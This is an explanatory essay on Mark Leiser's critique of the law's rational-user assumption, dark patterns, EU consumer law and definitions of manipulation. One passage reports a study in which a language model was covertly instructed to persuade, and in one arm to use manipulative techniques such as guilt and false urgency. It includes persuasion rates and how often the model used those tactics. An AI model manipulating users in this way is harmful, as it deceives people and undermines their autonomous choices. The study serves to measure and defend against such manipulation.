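# Mark Leiser on manipulation and the law's rational user

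## What does the law assume about the user, and why does Leiser reject it?

Mark Leiser is a legal scholar who studies dark patterns, designs that lead users into choices they would not otherwise make, usually to the provider's benefit. According to the Riga Graduate School of Law's staff profile, Leiser received a PhD from the University of Strathclyde in 2018, has taught at Leiden and VU Amsterdam, and also works on data protection and platform regulation. Deceptive Patterns' *Dr Mark Leiser* lists the European Commission's consumer-law team and the OECD among the bodies this work has informed. According to its publisher, Leiser's book *Dark patterns, deceptive design, and the law* (2025) explains how current laws in the EU and elsewhere fail to deal with such designs.

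In 2016 Leiser made a more basic complaint, that people who design rules for the internet wrongly picture its users as rational. Economists make this picture precise in the rational-choice model, which assumes that a person has complete, consistent preferences and picks the option that best satisfies those preferences, given the information available. "Complete" means that the person can rank any two options or is indifferent between them. "Consistent" means, among other things, that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The model does not require people to be selfish or very intelligent, but it does require their choices to follow from their preferences and information. A detail that is irrelevant to both, such as which option a web page preselects, should therefore make no difference.

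### The average consumer

EU consumer law uses a different standard, the average consumer, whom the Court of Justice describes as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, trace this standard to the *Cassis de Dijon* judgment of 1979, in which the Court preferred informing consumers to prohibiting commercial practices. A state has less reason to ban a product if a label can tell buyers what it contains. That policy only makes sense if buyers read labels, and the Court's later case law, notably *Gut Springenheide* (1998), assumed that the average consumer does.

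The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD) made the average consumer part of a general test of unfairness. Under Article 5(2), a practice is unfair if it breaches professional diligence, roughly the care expected of an honest trader, and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. A practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Where a trader targets a particular group, the test uses the average member of that group. An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority need not assess how the average consumer would react to them.

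Article 5(3) has a separate rule for vulnerable consumers. It covers identifiable groups that a trader could reasonably foresee would be especially open to a practice because of their "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The test is the practice's effect on the average member of the group. Everyone else is held to the ordinary benchmark, under which a practice that would fool only the very naive is lawful.

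### The problem with "dots"

Leiser's 2016 article, "The problem with 'dots'", instead criticises the theories scholars use to explain how anyone can regulate behaviour online. The best known comes from the American law professor Lawrence Lessig, who in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* described the individual as a "pathetic dot" constrained by four forces. When someone buys a flight online, law gives the buyer certain rights and duties, social norms make some conduct embarrassing, the market sets the price, and code (which Lessig also calls architecture) determines what the checkout page allows. A regulator can change the buyer's behaviour by adjusting any of the four.

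Andrew Murray objected that people are less passive than this. In *The Regulation of Cyberspace*, Murray argues that the dots form a network and influence one another, a view called network communitarianism. On this view, rules work best when the regulator designs them around the existing relations.

Leiser argues that Lessig and Murray, despite their disagreement, both treat their dots as rational actors, each with a complete set of preferences and the ability to gather all the information it needs to decide in line with them. But psychologists, and increasingly economists, have found that people judge by heuristics, mental shortcuts that can produce systematic errors. A regulator who relies on rational dots will therefore expect responses that do not come, and Leiser concludes that models built on rationality start from a false premise.

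In a note, Leiser cites *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), in which the US Supreme Court enforced a clause in three pages of fine print that fixed where passengers could sue the company. The passengers had conceded that they had notice of the clause, and the Court did not consider whether they were adequately informed. Leiser adds that banning such clauses might help even where communicating them better would not.

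In *Rationality's role in the online environment*, a research poster from Leiden, Leiser extends the criticism to Emily Laidlaw's theory of internet gatekeepers and to "almost all mainstream regulatory design". On the poster, the dot becomes a "free-flowing amoeba", open to many influences that its surroundings can amplify.

The finding that people are often prone to error does not support the conclusion Leiser draws from it in 2016, that online behaviour is "not rational at all". The same person who overlooks a ticked box may compare twelve airlines and find the cheapest fare. The poster has a more careful version, in which users are sometimes "prone to act less than rationally" and regulators should examine both the type of decision and the environment in which people make it. That version is easier to defend and more useful, since it directs regulators to particular screens and choices.

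### A box that starts ticked

An invented example shows how the rational-choice model differs from Leiser's view. An airline sells a ticket for €60, and its checkout page adds cancellation insurance for €12 with the box already ticked. A typical buyer has a 5% chance of losing the fare, so the insurance is worth €3 to them, plus €1 for peace of mind. Leaving the box ticked therefore makes this buyer €8 worse off. Unticking it takes one second, which is worth one cent to someone who values their time at €36 an hour.

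The rational-choice model predicts that the buyer unticks the box, and that ticking it in advance barely affects sales. If 100 out of every 1,000 buyers value the insurance at more than €12, the airline should sell them 100 policies whether the box starts empty or ticked, give or take the occasional buyer who values it within a cent of the price.

Now suppose the tick raises sales to 400. The 300 extra buyers have each paid €12 for something worth €4 to them, a combined loss of €2,400, and the airline has taken in another €3,600. Leaving the box ticked would be a rational response to the effort of unticking it only if the buyers' time were worth €28,800 an hour. The jump to 400 is made up, but the Dutch consumer authority, the ACM, counts pre-selected options among the design elements that can significantly influence decisions, as Bird & Bird's *Netherlands* reports.

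A better defence of rational choice is that the buyer may never have noticed the box. Reading the whole page carefully takes two minutes, or €1.20 of the buyer's time. If one checkout page in ten contains an €8 trap, careful reading saves an average of 80 cents a page, so it is sensible not to bother. Sensible people then end up buying insurance because of the tick. This reply defends the rational-choice model as defined above, because the person chooses well on the information they have. It does not defend the dot that Leiser attacks, which is assumed to have all the information it needs.

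Both explanations give lawmakers a reason to require an empty box rather than a sentence saying that the insurance is optional. The sentence does little for a person who is not reading, while the empty box protects that person, and anyone who wants the cover can tick it with almost no effort. The EU had already taken this approach five years before Leiser's article. Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive (2011) requires express consent to any extra payment and lets consumers claim the money back if they paid only because of a default option, so the law does not assume a rational user everywhere.

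It is also unclear whether Lessig's model needs a rational user. A pre-ticked box is code in Lessig's sense, and code can steer people who are not thinking at all, much as a locked door stops someone who has never considered whether to go in. The four forces can stay in the model whatever we assume about the psychology of the person they regulate. Murray's network can survive too, since people who copy one another's mistakes are still influencing one another. But any forecast of how strongly each force will work depends on psychology. A regulator who expects a disclosure rule (law) to cancel out a default (code) has assumed an attentive reader. Leiser's objection succeeds here, though it applies more to this way of using the models than to the models themselves.

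### Does the benchmark describe anyone?

The criticism of dots needs a further argument before it applies to the average consumer, because a legal benchmark may set a standard rather than describe how people behave. Drivers, for example, have to meet the standard of a careful driver, and evidence that many are careless doesn't refute that standard. Under the UCPD's recitals, the average consumer test is not a statistical one, and judges must use their own judgment. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on the *Compass Banca* judgment, goes further and argues that when judges decide how the average consumer reacts, they are ultimately deciding how much protection consumers should have.

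This defence has a good deal of merit, but the comparison with drivers is imperfect. The careful-driver standard binds the person who might cause harm, whereas the average-consumer standard limits traders based on how much care the potential victim should take, and real people who take less care bear the loss. The test also depends partly on fact, because a court has to decide whether a practice would change what somebody buys. If the judge imagines a buyer who notices every box, the court will allow practices that work on most of the public. Hinrichs and De Hert cite the legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch, who held that the law's imagined person needs constant adjustment to stay in touch with social reality. On this view, the psychology Leiser draws on cannot show that the benchmark is false, but it can show who is harmed by it.

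### *Compass Banca*

The Court of Justice of the European Union faced the issue directly in *Compass Banca SpA contre Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2024). Compass Banca, an Italian bank, offered customers a personal loan together with optional insurance against risks unrelated to the loan, and had them sign both contracts at once. The Italian competition authority found that customers commonly took the two for a single package. It asked for a seven-day gap between the signatures, and in 2019 it fined the bank €4.7 million. On appeal, Italy's Council of State asked the Court whether the average consumer was still *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational actor of economic theory, or whether the concept should reflect research on bounded rationality, which holds that limited attention, memory and information constrain people's decisions.

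The Court kept the definition but interpreted it more loosely. "Reasonably well-informed" covers what any consumer can be presumed to know, and the trader must supply the details of the transaction. A consumer can be "reasonably observant and circumspect" and still have cognitive biases. Earlier judgments had accepted that attention varies with the product and that buyers in technical markets are unlikely to understand every part of an offer. Advocate General Emiliou, who advised the Court, had gone further. Hinrichs and De Hert report that he argued the average consumer never was *homo economicus*, because people who always acted rationally would not need protection against distorted choices.

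The Court added that the mere risk of a bias is not enough. An authority must establish that, in the particular circumstances, the practice could sway a reasonably informed and attentive person enough to materially distort their behaviour. The Court held that offering a loan and insurance together, as the bank did, does not by itself amount to pressure, so it is not automatically "aggressive" under the UCPD. It might still be misleading, which was for the Italian court to decide. Once a national authority has found a practice unfair, it may impose a cooling-off period if no less intrusive remedy would be equally effective.

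Hinrichs and De Hert call this "a very cautious adaptation" and expect national courts to diverge on how much proof is enough. Jakubek (2026), in *The Legal Uncertainty of the Regulatory Regime Governing Online Choice Architecture*, is more positive about the direction of the Court's recent case law. She counts it among the signs that the shift scholars asked for is under way, though she too finds the result ambiguous. Under the judgment, a consumer authority could use the jump from 100 policies to 400 as evidence against the airline in the example, but the number alone would not be enough, because the test is not statistical. Leiser's claim that the law presumes a rational user therefore needs qualifying after 2024. Under EU consumer law, the average person can be biased, but the authority has to prove that the bias mattered.

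### The Digital Fairness Act

Some of the Court's critics wanted the definition rewritten, and the planned replacement of the UCPD gave them a chance to push for this. The Commission asked for views on whether the definition should better reflect how people behave online, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. The European consumer organisation BEUC called for an update in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The ACM drafted a definition that describes consumers as short of time and mental capacity and often reliant on heuristics. This is close to Leiser's 2016 complaint. A policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026) addressed the trader's side of the test instead, proposing that exploiting "digital vulnerability" should count as a breach of professional diligence. The term reflects the idea that anyone can be vulnerable online, because sellers can detect people's weak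 moments or create them.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would repeal the UCPD and re-enact its substance as a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would keep the general clause on unfair practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) sets out the larger changes article by article. Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". A new blacklist would name deceptive designs that are unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could extend it without new legislation. For a design on that list, nobody would have to prove that the average consumer, a reasonably attentive person, would have missed it.

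The rule on vulnerable consumers, which now covers disability, age and credulity, would also cover a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a person's judgment. Someone who urgently needs a loan might qualify, but a tired person at a checkout page probably would not. Vulnerability would therefore remain an exception, whereas scholars of digital vulnerability describe it as a general condition.

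Early reactions are mixed. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, find that the proposal puts valuable ideas into legal language but question its scope and coherence. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes several of the measures in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* but objects that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the article on personalised advertising leaves out a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, although the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included one. When the proposal appeared, neither the European Parliament nor the Council had taken a position.

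## Which psychology does Leiser put in the rational user's place?

Leiser replaces the rational user with a person who relies on heuristics, or mental shortcuts. In *AstroTurfing, 'CyberTurfing' and other online persuasion campaigns* (2016), he draws on two rival schools to outline this psychology. Both hold that people judge by such shortcuts, but they disagree about how often the shortcuts fail and what to blame when they do.

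Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky founded the first school, heuristics and biases. Its researchers choose a standard of correct reasoning, such as probability theory or the rational-choice model, and look for systematic departures from it. In an experiment described in 1974, Kahneman and Tversky spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. People started from the irrelevant number and adjusted too little, which is called anchoring.

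Gerd Gigerenzer leads the second school, which studies "fast-and-frugal" heuristics. Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein asked American and German students whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. Many of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio and picked the city they recognised. That works because people talk more about large cities. It works less well for choosing toothpaste, because a company can buy familiarity with advertising. For Gigerenzer, whether a heuristic is rational depends on how well it suits the setting.

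Leiser calls people "mentally lazy" and "quite poor at decision making", the harshest language of the first school. Leiser also says that heuristics usually lead to good outcomes, and cites Gigerenzer on how they guide the search for information. These statements are compatible, since Kahneman and Tversky also thought heuristics were generally useful. But Leiser does not choose between the two explanations of error, which lawmakers may need to do.

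### Correct the user or change the setting?

If a user errs because of a flaw in their thinking, the natural remedy is to correct the thinking, for instance with a warning, or to protect the user from the result, for instance with a cooling-off period; if a good heuristic fails because of the setting, it is to change the setting. Brenncke (2022), in *Reconceptualizing Behaviorally Informed Consumer Law and Policy*, gives the example of a casino, where slot machines celebrate wins with lights and sounds but rarely signal losses. Gamblers who estimate their chances from what they see and hear are using a method that works well in most places, but it fails here because the casino has chosen what they see and hear. A regulator who accepts this explanation could require the machines to signal losses as clearly as wins.

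In practice the two schools overlap. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised changing defaults to steer people's choices, built on Kahneman and Tversky, while Gigerenzer wants people to be taught at school to understand risk. Still, Gigerenzer's school of psychology makes it harder to assume that the user is what needs fixing.

Each school also has a weakness as a basis for law. The first often measures people against a standard that nobody could meet. Brenncke notes that no person or machine could compute the best possible basket of goods in a reasonable time, even in a supermarket that stocks only 100 products. Shoppers who fall short of that standard are not necessarily shopping badly, so the fact that people use heuristics does not by itself show that they are irrational.

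The second school judges a heuristic by its accuracy, its speed and how little information it needs, but it is unclear how much weight each deserves. Accuracy is hard to define when a choice depends on taste. Because how well a heuristic does depends on the setting, a regulator cannot assume that a finding about casinos also applies to checkout pages.

### Fake crowds

Astroturfing means passing off a paid campaign as spontaneous public support. One of Leiser's examples is a blog by "Jim and Laura", who drove across America in a camper van, slept in Wal-Mart car parks and reported how happy the employees seemed. The blog did not mention that a group set up by Wal-Mart's public relations firm was paying for the trip. Automated accounts can now fake public support on social media at little cost.

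According to Leiser, such campaigns exploit the repetition heuristic, by which people find a claim more credible the more people report it. He describes experiments in which a favourable piece of information was more persuasive when several members of a group held it than when only one did. He does not name the researchers or give sample sizes, and the footnote cites a law review article by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. The experiments as described support the claim that repetition persuades, but they don't test how readers respond to an invented crowd, because the people in them really did hold the information.

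Relying on repetition is often sensible. Suppose a traveller thinks a hotel is equally likely to be good or bad. If 80% of guests at good hotels praise them, compared with 40% at bad ones, each favourable review doubles the odds that the hotel is good. If five guests picked at random all praise it, the odds rise to 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. But if a marketing firm wrote all five reviews and would have done so for any client, they carry no information about the hotel, and the probability should have stayed at 50%.

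A perfectly rational traveller who did not know about the firm would also have reached 97%. The mistake comes from the false belief that the reviewers are independent, which the firm deliberately created. Astroturfing therefore fits Gigerenzer's explanation better than the idea that people are lazy thinkers. Leiser himself calls it "a deceit on the rational actor", although he argues three pages earlier that human beings are not rational actors.

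This weakens Leiser's complaint about the law. He argues that existing rules don't adequately account for the threat, and notes that they protect a "reasonable" consumer in the United States and an average consumer in the EU. The US Federal Trade Commission does not treat an advertisement as deceptive merely because it fools some gullible or inattentive people. But a well-disguised fake crowd also fools careful people, so a test based on careful people should cover it.

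EU law doesn't need the test here, because the UCPD's blacklist bans traders from posing as consumers in all circumstances. A 2019 amendment explicitly added fake reviews. Leiser accepts that commercial astroturfing is "largely regulated" and gives examples of enforcement. In 2013, for instance, 19 companies agreed to pay New York State a total of $350,000 and stop selling fake reviews.

The remaining gaps have other causes. The UCPD protects only consumers' economic interests, so it does not cover a campaign that fakes support for a political party. Detection is also difficult, because a campaign that catches on soon spreads in the same way as a genuine one. Leiser's main remedies for these problems are software that looks for suspicious patterns in how messages spread, whatever their content, and a requirement that political marketing firms disclose their backers to the UK's Electoral Commission.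 Leiser would also warn users about the consequences of passing on fake messages, but calls the hope of making them understand the danger in everything they read "noble, but unachievable". Most of these measures change the user's environment, and the case for them does not depend on thinking that users reason badly.

### Is "subconscious" the same as "fast"?

Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularised a dual-process account of the psychology of error. On this account, we make most judgments with fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and sometimes check them with slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). A buyer in a hurry leaves the airline's insurance box ticked because she accepts the page automatically, using System 1, and doesn't check it with System 2.

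Leiser makes little use of the two-system account of thinking. The astroturfing article does not divide thinking into two systems. *Psychological Patterns and Article 5 of the AI Act* (Leiser, 2024) cites a paper on "impulsive versus reflective influences" on health behaviour, but only in a source note to a table, beside the entry on subliminal messages. Its argument relies on a distinction between conscious and subconscious influence. Leiser wants courts to read the Act's ban on techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" as covering those that influence people "at a subconscious level".

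Thinking fast is different from being unaware of an influence. Someone who sees a countdown clock and buys in a panic is thinking fast but is fully aware of the clock. The traveller may spend an hour comparing reviews, which is slow thinking, and never suspect that one firm wrote them all.

"Subconscious" also covers several kinds of ignorance. In one of Leiser's examples, an AI system detects that a user is bored and plays a sound too faint to notice, which keeps the user engaged. In another, a system responds more slowly at the moment of an important decision. The user may well notice the delay but not know it is deliberate. A ban on influences that people cannot perceive would cover the sound, but probably not the delay.

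Scientists have also challenged dual-process accounts themselves. In *The Mythical Number Two*, David Melnikoff and John Bargh (2018) argue that the features supposed to define each of the two systems do not reliably occur together. An experienced driver changes gear quickly and without effort, but also intentionally. If speed, effort, intention and awareness can vary separately, a court cannot infer from a quick response that the influence was unconscious.

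Arie Kruglanski and Gigerenzer raised a second objection in 2011, arguing that intuitive and deliberate judgments follow the same kinds of rules. Brenncke uses their work to show that people can choose a heuristic consciously. An investor might think for a week and then split the money equally among four funds. Equal division is a heuristic, but the investor chose it deliberately.

Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich (2013), who defend dual-process accounts, reply that only one difference is essential. Deliberate thinking depends on working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information, and automatic thinking does not. Differences in speed and awareness only tend to accompany this one. Evans and Stanovich thus defend a more modest theory, but they also concede that being fast is not the same as being unconscious. These objections do little to weaken Leiser's 2024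 argument, since it does not rely on two systems, but they do mean that lawyers cannot use the evidence for fast thinking to prove influence beneath awareness.

### What experiments have measured

Leiser's main experimental example is *Adaptive Persuasive Systems* (2012), a study by Maurits Kaptein and colleagues. They used a questionnaire to build a "persuasion profile" for each participant, a record of the techniques likely to work on that person, such as appeals to authority or to what others do. Then, for two weeks, they sent 73 people text messages encouraging them to snack less. Messages that matched a person's profile reduced snacking more than messages chosen at random or deliberately mismatched.

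Leiser treats the result as evidence of how powerfully a system can steer people once it knows their psychology. The result is some evidence that matching helps, but the trial was small. According to Leiser, participants did not know that the texts contained persuasive content suited to them. But the researchers did not compare these participants with people who did know, so the study cannot show that secrecy added to the effect. The texts also urged people towards a goal that many of them probably shared, which makes this a mild test of manipulation.

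In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested designs that worked against users. They offered a large sample of American adults a dubious identity-theft protection plan. When the screen simply let people accept or decline, about 11% accepted. A mild version recommended accepting and made declining take extra steps, and about 26% accepted. An aggressive version added more screens, enforced waits and a confusing question, and about 42% accepted.

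Luguri and Strahilevitz assigned people to the versions at random, so they could estimate how many bought because of the design. Of every 100 people shown the mild version, about 15 bought who would otherwise have declined. This is close to the UCPD's test of whether a practice leads people to take decisions they would not otherwise have taken. An authority with figures like these for a real trader would have a much stronger case than one that could only point to a known bias.

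The results give less support to the idea that influence has to be hidden to work. In a second experiment, concealed information and trick questions were among the most effective designs, but so was obstruction, which people can see. The aggressive version in the first experiment made many participants angry but still sold the most plans. Leiser imagines a system that learns that people are susceptible to urgency and then bombards them with appeals to act at once. Such messages had no clear effect on sales. A few people could be susceptible even if there is no clear effect on average, so the finding doesn't refute Leiser's scenario, but someone would have to test it.

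In the largest of these studies, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They then either read one-sided information cards or talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. In one version the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, and in the other they told it not to deceive or invent facts.

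The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side ended up on the side the cards or the model favoured. The percentages come from the counts Akbulut and colleagues report.

| Subject | One-sided cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

For policy and investment, both versions of the model clearly beat the cards, but the differences between the two versions were small enough to be due to chance. For supplements, only the manipulative version beat the cards. In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers had asked for them and in 8.8% when they had not. More manipulation did not reliably mean more success. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the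 model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it disparaged some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, since the model may have used different techniques on different people.

Akbulut and colleagues did not isolate the effect of secrecy either. Both versions of the model had a hidden goal, and the cards were slanted too. The researchers would need a third version, with its goal disclosed at the start, to measure what concealment adds. They leave to future research the highly personalised, subliminal techniques that worry Leiser most. They also report that earlier studies conflict on whether tailoring a message helps, with one finding a significant advantage and another only small effects.

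### When a bias does no harm

Brenncke argues that even proof that a design exploits a bias would not be a sufficient reason for the state to act, because a bias is a departure from some standard of good choice and a departure need not hurt anyone. Two biases can cancel out, so an investor who is too optimistic about shares but also too afraid of losses may end up with a sensible portfolio. Brenncke thinks the state should intervene to prevent harm, and that what counts as harm depends on what the law aims to protect, which might be consumers' welfare, privacy or autonomy.

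The reverse also happens. The traveller with the five fake reviews reasoned well and still booked a bad hotel. A law that required proof of bias might miss this case, so Brenncke proposes a definition of exploitation that leaves bias out. It covers commercial practices that place cues in people's surroundings, predictably affect which heuristics people use or how they apply them, and thereby cause harm. Proof would remain difficult, because people differ and laboratory results may not carry over to real markets. Brenncke suggests lawmakers could presume that a practice works once there is robust evidence for it, which would ease the burden that *Compass Banca* places on authorities.

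All 400 buyers may have left the airline's box ticked without thinking, and a test of bias would treat them alike. But 100 of them valued the insurance at more than its price and would have bought it anyway, so only the other 300 lost money. Under this approach, the airline has harmed 300 people if the law aims to protect consumers' welfare, but it may have wronged all 400 if the law aims to protect autonomy.

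## When does influence become manipulation, and what does it damage?

Anyone who thinks the airline wronged all 400 buyers, including the 100 who wanted the insurance, needs a definition of manipulation that does not depend on losing money. Leiser and Santos (2024), in *Dark Patterns, Enforcement, and the Emerging Digital Design Acquis*, offer one in a footnote. They define manipulation as "influence that subverts the user's capacity to make a conscious decision". (Cristiana Santos is a legal scholar at Utrecht University, and "acquis" is the EU's word for its accumulated law.)

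To distinguish types of manipulation, they refer to *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, which defines online manipulation more narrowly, as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it.

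For Cass Sunstein, manipulation need not be covert. *Defining Manipulation* (2025), the first chapter of a book on the subject, defines it as influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for "reflective and deliberative choice". Sunstein's earlier *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) described it as influence that does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" that capacity. The change matters because plenty of harmless influence does not engage people's reflection. In *Manipulation*, for example, Sunstein asks readers to consider a city that makes clean energy the default but lets customers switch to save money. Most customers will never think about the default, but the city arguably respects their ability to do so if it tells them about it and makes switching easy. The newer wording handles this case better, though much depends on how "respect" is interpreted.

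Sunstein also separates the question of whether an act is manipulative from whether it is wrong. A doctor might manipulate a patient to spare them a serious health risk, and that could be the right thing to do. So even people who agree that a design is manipulative can disagree about whether to ban it.

### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Suppose the airline leaves the insurance box empty but asks again on each of the next five screens, and the buyer finally says yes to make the questions stop. The buyer knows what the airline wants and how it is trying to get it. This isn't manipulation under the definition that requires covertness, but it may well be under Sunstein's, because the airline is wearing the buyer down rather than giving them a reason.

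Nagging is a difficult case for Leiser and Santos. They count it among the "visible" dark patterns, which they call overtly manipulative, but the worn-down buyer has made a conscious decision. They could reasonably reply that fatigue weakens the capacity for conscious decision even in someone who can see what is going on, but they would then have to give up covertness as a requirement for manipulation.

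Philosophers have the same difficulty. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) points out that people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulation, even though these are hard not to notice. Some philosophers answer that the manipulator must at least hide their intentions, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide theirs. Others accept that manipulation can be either trickery or pressure, and then have to explain what the two have in common.

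Noggle himself proposes that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery might give someone a false belief or an emotion that does not suit the situation, while pressure gets them to act against their better judgement. On this account, the airline has manipulated a buyer who gives in while still thinking the insurance is a bad deal, but not one who calmly decides that €12 is a fair price for being left alone, although that buyer has every right to be annoyed.

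Lawmakers have a practical reason not to require that manipulation be hidden, since open obstruction worked so well in Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment. Whether an influence is hidden still matters when choosing a remedy. Telling people about a hidden influence may stop it working, but telling a nagged buyer about the nagging achieves nothing, and a limit on repeated prompts would work better. A definition that includes open influence is also broader, and Sunstein warns that a general legal right not to be manipulated could be vague and cover too much. He suggests starting with bans on particular practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in schemes that take people's money.

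### Sorting the designs

Leiser had already written about both trickery and pressure. *Illuminating Manipulative Design* (Yang and Leiser, 2023) identifies seventeen common dark patterns and proposes a classification that fits the UCPD, which has separate rules for misleading and aggressive practices. Some patterns rely on "information asymmetry", in which the trader knows something the consumer does not. A cleaning fee that appears only on the last screen would be an example. Others cause "free choice repression", as would a subscription that takes six screens to cancel.

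Leiser and Santos instead sort designs by how hard they are to spot. They read roughly 118 decisions by data protection, consumer and competition authorities, issued up to January 2023, and matched the practices to the OECD's list of dark patterns. Visible patterns include preselected options and misleading countdown clocks. "Darker" patterns take some investigation to detect. In one case, a company had labelled third-party cookies as technically essential, so they stayed in place after the user clicked "reject all".

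The "darkest" patterns lie in the system architecture, meaning the code, data and algorithms behind the interface. Some are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same result. An outside auditor could inspect these. Others are stochastic, often because they use machine learning. They can treat identical inputs differently in ways that even their developers cannot predict, and detecting them requires inside information.

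Leiser and Santos stress that the tiers rank patterns by how detectable they are, not by how severe. A countdown clock that panics someone into buying a €2,000 holiday does more damage than an algorithm that promotes a hotel costing €2 extra without the user noticing. Leiser is less careful about this distinction in his 2024 article on the AI Act, where he calls the patterns in the system architecture the "most pernicious".

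The enforcement record supports only two of the tiers, because none of the decisions involved a darkest pattern. Leiser and Santos suggest that evidence is missing or that regulators lack the capacity to find it. Such patterns may also be rare, and they accept that there is no substantial evidence of widespread targeting of individual vulnerabilities. One real case they offer is Google, which paid nearly $392 million in 2022 to settle a complaint that it stored users' locations after they had turned tracking off. The storage was invisible, but the complaint is that Google disregarded a decision users had already made, which is different from manipulating them into it.

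### Five kinds of psychological pattern

Leiser's 2024 article divides the techniques in the system architecture into five categories. The table lists one technique from each category and the harm Leiser thinks it could cause.

| Category | Example | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory manipulation | Background audio that alters mood | Anxiety or stress |
| Algorithmic manipulation | Slow responses when a user tries to opt out | Loss of privacy, unwanted consent |
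| Behavioural conditioning | Giving or withholding feedback to steer behaviour | Addiction to a service |
| System dependency and control | Lock-in, which makes a service costly to leave | Reduced autonomy, over-reliance |
| Structural manipulation | A provider that knows far more than its users | Financial loss, unfair treatment |

The evidence for sensory manipulation is weak. Leiser lists impulsive behaviour and unhealthy consumption among the possible effects of subliminal messages, which people cannot consciously perceive. Yet Leiser and Santos report a meta-analysis of earlier experiments in which subliminal stimuli had a negligible and statistically insignificant effect. The meta-analysis appeared in a 2004 book, so it cannot rule out that a modern system could have a larger effect by testing thousands of stimuli on each person, but that claim would need support from new experiments.

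Leiser also links colour to stress and anxiety, citing an article on the design of healing spaces and an exploratory study of colour in marketing. Research on rooms is weak evidence for how the colour of a button affects people. Researchers could easily test this directly by showing the same page in two colours to randomly chosen users and comparing what they do and how they feel. Designers can use colour to mislead, for example by putting a pale grey "decline" button on a white page, but that works by making the button hard to see and need not affect anyone's mood.

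Lock-in is real, but it is probably not manipulation. Someone might have 50 friends on a messaging app, each worth €1 a month to them. A rival app has better privacy, which they value at €10 a month, but only five of the friends use it. Staying is worth €50 a month and switching is worth €15, so a perfectly rational and well-informed person stays. If the two apps had to exchange messages, the rival would be worth €60 and the same person would switch. The provider has power over this user because their friends are on its app, but nobody has interfered with the user's thinking. This is a problem of market power, and a rule requiring the apps to exchange messages would address it better than a ban on manipulation.

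In *A Theory of Exploitation for Consumer Law*, Brenncke (2023) separates such cases with a test. A business exploits a bias only if its practice influences real consumers but would not influence a model rational consumer. The ticked insurance box meets this test, but the friends on the messaging app do not.

Some philosophers would still call lock-in manipulation, because they count arranging people's circumstances as a form of it. In an example from Joel Rudinow, a man fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer, who takes him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist realises he is faking, but hospital rules force her to admit him. He has manoeuvred her into admitting him without affecting her judgement. A provider that deliberately makes leaving expensive does something similar, though "psychological pattern" is then the wrong name for it. The name fits another technique in Leiser's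 dependency category much better, in which a provider deliberately interrupts a service and users keep coming back, as gamblers do when winnings are irregular.

### Losing autonomy without injury

Leiser and Santos describe autonomy as the capacity to make one's own choices, which requires the competence to choose and the ability to authentically endorse one's reasons. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation can cost people money but think the damage to autonomy is more fundamental. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) also separates an objection based on autonomy and dignity from one based on welfare.

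People can therefore have a complaint even if they were not harmed. The participants in Kaptein's study may have been better off for snacking less, but they did not know the texts contained persuasion matched to their profiles.

It is harder to show that manipulation always reduces autonomy. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a 2019 reply to Susser and colleagues, Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock argue that a victim of manipulation can remain fully autonomous, and that anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy needs empirical evidence for it. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulators typically leave people's power to choose intact, since they rely on their victims to use it. A good reply is that someone who chooses based on false information is less able to achieve their own aims, which is also a loss of autonomy, but this reply covers only manipulation that misleads.

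In the airline example, the 100 buyers who value the insurance at more than €12 would endorse the purchase if someone pointed it out to them. They arguably lost little autonomy, although the airline never really asked them. The other 300 would reject the purchase if they learned of it.

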